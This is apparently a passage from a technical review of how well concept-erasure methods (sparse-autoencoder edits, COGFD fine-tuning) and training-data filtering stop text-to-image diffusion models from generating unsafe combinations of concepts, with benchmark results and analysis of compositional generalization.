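ESD removed the pair by destroying both the object and the style. SAeUron mostly kept the object and lost the style, as if it had switched off a latent for "cartoon". This fits how its autoencoder learns. Twenty object features and 50 style features can describe all 1,000 pairs in the part of the benchmark these studies use, so training for sparse reconstruction does little to encourage a feature for any particular pair. The features that respond most to cartoon dogs will therefore often be features for cartoons or for dogs.

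SAEmnesia shows the opposite pattern, even though *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* adapted it for this test by treating each pair as one concept with its own label and feature. Labelling pairs is therefore not enough. SAEmnesia's training does not penalize a feature for also responding to other concepts, so a feature for dogs in general would satisfy the training objective.

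A sparse autoencoder can represent a combination properly, because its features have a threshold. With a now standing for a dog and b for cartoon style, a feature with the value

max(0, a + b − 1)

is 1 for a cartoon dog and 0 for any other dog or cartoon. The threshold supplies the interaction that a purely linear edit lacks. Subtracting this feature's direction would change only the pictures that contain the whole combination.

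SAEParate's training encourages features that distinguish combinations of object and style. Two pictures belong to the same class only if they share both. In the part of the loss that separates classes, pictures that share only one count four times as much as other pictures. Suppose a cartoon dog has similarity 0.9 to another cartoon dog and 0.8 to a cartoon flower. The loss is then 0.67, compared with 0.21 without the extra weight, so training pushes the flower away more strongly. SAEParate's hidden layer may also have helped, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the extra weight.

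### The cost of labelling pairs

SAEParate's training treated only the 50 target pairs as separate classes, and these pairs had to make up at least a fifth of every batch. Training took about 69 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 46 for the autoencoder that handled 20 single objects. The researchers then tuned each pair separately, choosing 2 to 13 features and a multiplier from −1 to −11. When they used a multiplier of −7 for every pair, removal stayed at about 94%, but the scores for the same style and the same object both fell to about 85%.

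In a smaller training run, paraphrasing the prompts with synonyms for the objects and descriptions of the styles lowered removal from 86.2% to 81.3%, but other pictures were preserved as well as before.

The number of possible pairs grows much faster than the number of concepts. Just 203 concepts form 20,503 pairs, more than the 20,480 features in this autoencoder. A thousand concepts form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Most combinations are harmless and need no feature, but someone has to list the harmful ones, and there is no protection against any that are left out.

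### Concept combination erasing

Part of this listing can be automated. In *Erasing Concept Combinations from Text-to-Image Diffusion Model*, Nie, Yao and colleagues (2025) observe that many combinations can express the same harmful theme. Removing the combination of children and wine is of little use if the model can still draw teenagers with beer. Their method, COGFD, has two stages.

In the first stage, a language model takes one harmful combination, generates others with the same theme, and splits each combination into its parts. A second copy of the model checks the result and prompts the first to correct any errors. The process then repeats from the new combinations, producing a graph of combinations to erase and parts to protect.

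The second stage fine-tunes the image generator. For any prompt, let D be the distance between the noise predictions of the edited and original models, added up over the early steps of generation. The loss for a combination m with parts c₁, …, cₖ is

α · exp(−D(m)) + (1 − α) · exp(D(c₁) + … + D(cₖ)).

The first term of the loss falls as the model's behaviour on the combination moves away from the original. The second is lowest when the model's behaviour on each part stays the same. The loss uses only early steps because they form the broad structure of a picture, including which objects appear together, while later steps fill in detail.

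Nie and colleagues tested both ideas on object and style pairs. The table gives CLIP scores:

| Version | Combinations | Individual parts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| COGFD, first quarter of the steps | 22.4 | 29.8 |
| COGFD, last quarter of the steps | 31.0 | 30.2 |
| COGFD without splitting into parts | 20.8 | 25.0 |

The last row confirms that the parts need explicit protection. Without it, the model erased the combination slightly more thoroughly but damaged the parts much more.

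In another experiment, the researchers erased 100 object-style pairs, one at a time, fine-tuning each model until the classifiers no longer recognised either the object or the style in pictures of the target pair. They then checked the pairs that shared an object or a style with the target.

| Method | Object recognised when the pairs share it | Style recognised when the pairs share it |
|---|---|---|
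| Original model | 98.8% | 98.8% |
| COGFD | 93.7% | 92.2% |
| SalUn | 91.6% | 42.8% |
| UCE | 87.3% | 73.1% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 69.4% | 89.7% |
| ESD | 47.5% | 41.1% |

SalUn mostly removed the style, and Forget-Me-Not, another fine-tuning method, mostly removed the object. Nie and colleagues conclude that such methods tend to erase a combination by removing one of its parts. COGFD preserved both the style and the object about as well as SAEParate did in its own test, and did so without a sparse autoencoder. Training the generator's weights can therefore also target the interaction between concepts.

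The older methods did much better here than in UnlearnCanvas. UCE preserved 87.3% and 73.1% here, but only 5.7% and 4.5% in the corresponding columns of UnlearnCanvas. Both studies used Stable Diffusion 1.5, so each method's settings probably matter a lot. For methods that train gradually, stopping as soon as the target is gone may also avoid unnecessary damage.

For harmful content, Nie and colleagues built a collection of ten themes with 100 combinations each. They erased one combination per theme and had people judge pictures made from the other 99. COGFD left the fewest inappropriate pictures in every theme. This result most favours the graph, because the other methods had no information about the 99 related combinations.

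### Unsafe pairs in newer generators

COGFD was much less effective in a later and larger test. For *When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) collected 51 pairs of concepts that are acceptable individually but together suggest something unsafe, such as hateful, violent, sexual or illegal content. They wrote about 20,000 prompts and trained a classifier to judge the pictures. A generator fails on a prompt only if the picture contains both concepts and has the unsafe meaning. Its defence rate is the share of prompts on which it doesn't fail.

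Generators that followed instructions better usually had lower defence rates. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had a defence rate of 58.5%, and Flux had 1.6%. Most of the older model's apparent safety came from failing to draw both concepts together, which it did in fewer than half of the pictures. When it did draw both, it avoided the unsafe meaning only 14.7% of the time, compared with 0.9% for Flux.

The researchers then applied nine methods to SDXL for the ten pairs with the most prompts: two that only changed the prompt and seven erasure methods. The defence rate was 22.8% before these methods were applied and between 24.4% and 44.6% afterwards. COGFD reached 37.6%. No method came close to solving the problem, though most were designed for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran with default settings, so better tuning might raise these figures.

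Zhang, Liang and colleagues put more weight on a conditional rate, which counts only pictures that contain both concepts. COGFD raised this rate from 6.2% to only 11.8%. The conditional rate helps identify generators that are safe only because they produce poor images, but it is unfair to a method that works by keeping the two concepts apart. The ordinary defence rate counts such separation as a success, but even by that measure COGFD fails on more than three-fifths of the prompts.

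COGFD had small side effects on ordinary prompts. The model drew single concepts correctly in 95.4% of cases, down from 95.9%, and harmless combinations in 89.6%, down from 89.8%. On prompts for other unsafe pairs, both concepts appeared in 74.5% of pictures, down from 88.5%. The paper counts this drop as unwanted damage, although few people would object to it. Several other methods also made the model worse at drawing harmless combinations, which is consistent with other researchers' finding that removing nudity harmed counting and positioning.

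The pairs were also hard to detect. One image filter caught 21.5% of the unsafe pictures. After training on half of the new data, it caught 90.6% of them, but only 68.3% when the test pairs were absent from training.

The way CLIP represents these pictures may be part of the reason. In a plot of CLIP's image vectors, the unsafe pictures lay close to pictures of their separate parts or between them, and formed no group of their own. If a combination lies exactly between its parts, a linear test that passes both parts must also pass the combination, since its score is a weighted average of theirs. In the disentangled code, by contrast, (1, 1) lies beyond both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the test a + b > 1.5 separates the combination from its parts. The plot is only suggestive, because showing the vectors in two dimensions can distort distances, but it illustrates how disentanglement could help a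 filter even where it can't remove a concept cleanly.

### Training without unsafe pictures

A developer could also try to prevent the problem by removing unsafe pictures from the training data. Stable Diffusion 2.0 still produced explicit images after such filtering, but it also differed from earlier versions in other ways. In a controlled experiment, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026, *No Safe Dose*) trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter generator several times and varied only the training pictures. They then gave each model 9,000 prompts for unsafe content and 1,000 harmless prompts, and used a classifier to judge the resulting images.

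| Unsafe share of training pictures | Unsafe results, all prompts | Prompts seeking unsafe content | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.6% | 18.3% | 1.2% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 22.8% | 0.9% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 28.2% | 1.0% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 29.2% | 0.5% |

Filtering helped, and the proportion of unsafe pictures mattered more than their number. With the same 96,000 unsafe pictures, 20.6% of results were unsafe when the collection held 7.9 million pictures and 26.2% when it held one million. The loss in quality was negligible. The Fréchet inception distance was 28.1 with full filtering and 27.9 with the unfiltered collection, and the CLIP scores were almost identical.

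But the model trained on no pictures labelled unsafe still produced unsafe ones in a sixth of cases. This may be because the filter missed some, since at least two of three other classifiers flagged 1.0% of the pictures that passed it. Friedrich and colleagues consider this far too little to matter, which is surprising given their own finding that 1.2% of unsafe pictures adds four points. Their stricter test is more convincing, because the rate only fell to 13.6% when they removed every picture that any of the four classifiers flagged. The main training pictures came from other image generators, but training on filtered photographs from the web gave an even higher rate of 23.1%.

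The text encoder explains part of the remainder. It was already trained and stayed fixed, so filtering the images could not change what it had learned about unsafe words. The rate was 14.7% with CLIP as the encoder and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Removing the direction for unsafe content from CLIP's output did not lower the rate. This rules out the simple explanation that one linear direction causes the problem, but the encoder could still contribute in other ways.

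Friedrich and colleagues suspect that the generator assembles unsafe pictures from safe parts, though they infer this mainly by ruling out other explanations and do not test it directly. Differences between categories offer some support. Nudity and sexual content, which depend on the generator having learned what particular things look like, became more common in the generated pictures as their share of the training data rose, while hate and self-harm showed no clear trend. Whether a scene is hateful often depends on how ordinary things appear together, and those things remain in the training data when a filter removes only unsafe pictures.

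Further training also reduced the benefit of filtering. Training the fully filtered model on about 3,000 attractive pictures, all safe according to the four classifiers, raised the rate from 16.6% to 25.3%. The researchers think this may be because the model became generally more capable and realistic.

### Drawing combinations that were never in the data

Filtering can remove a harmful combination only if the generator cannot combine factors that never appeared together in its training data. Suppose a developer removes every picture of a child with alcohol but keeps many pictures of children and many of alcohol. A generator that has learned the two factors separately and can combine them freely will still produce the harmful picture when prompted.

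Evidence is mixed on whether disentangled models are better at handling new combinations of familiar factors. Montero and colleagues began testing this in 2021 by withholding some combinations from training. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) summarises their studies as showing that more disentanglement does not necessarily improve results on new combinations, and calls the relationship an open question. According to *Vector-based Representation is the Key* (2023), two studies of variational autoencoders, one of them by Montero and colleagues, found no correlation, or even an inverse one, between disentanglement and performance on new combinations.

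*Correcting Flaws in Common Disentanglement Metrics* (2023) tested whether a classifier could identify shape and size from a model's latents for new combinations of the two. For a β-VAE trained on images of 3D shapes, the classifier got both right in 14.8% of cases after an adjustment for guessing, and on dSprites it did no better than chance. The same kind of classifier was accurate on a random test set, where the combinations were familiar. The latents for shape evidently encoded it somewhat differently at different sizes.

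The model in *Structured Disentangled Representations* (2018) succeeded in reconstructing some combinations of digit and stroke, such as thick sevens, that researchers had removed from its training data. Thickness changes a seven much as it changes any other digit. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites Montero and colleagues for the finding that highly disentangled models can fail when the factors interact. A child holding a glass involves such an interaction, because the hand and the glass have to fit together.

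Most of these experiments used small models and simple pictures, so they are weak evidence of how often a large text-to-image model would fail. Flux drew the requested concepts in 99.4% of the harmless combinations that Zhang, Liang and colleagues tested, though some of those combinations were probably in its training data. If current generators combine concepts even half as well when the combination is new, removing pictures of it from the training data will not stop them from drawing it.

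A developer who relies on filtering therefore needs the generator to fail at one particular combination while still producing many harmless new ones. Separate, freely combinable factors make that less likely. They are useful for removing a single concept cleanly, but they also let the generator rebuild a missing combination from its parts. To prevent this by filtering alone, the developer would have to remove one of the parts from the training data entirely, which would limit what the generator can produce as much as switching off that part's latent.
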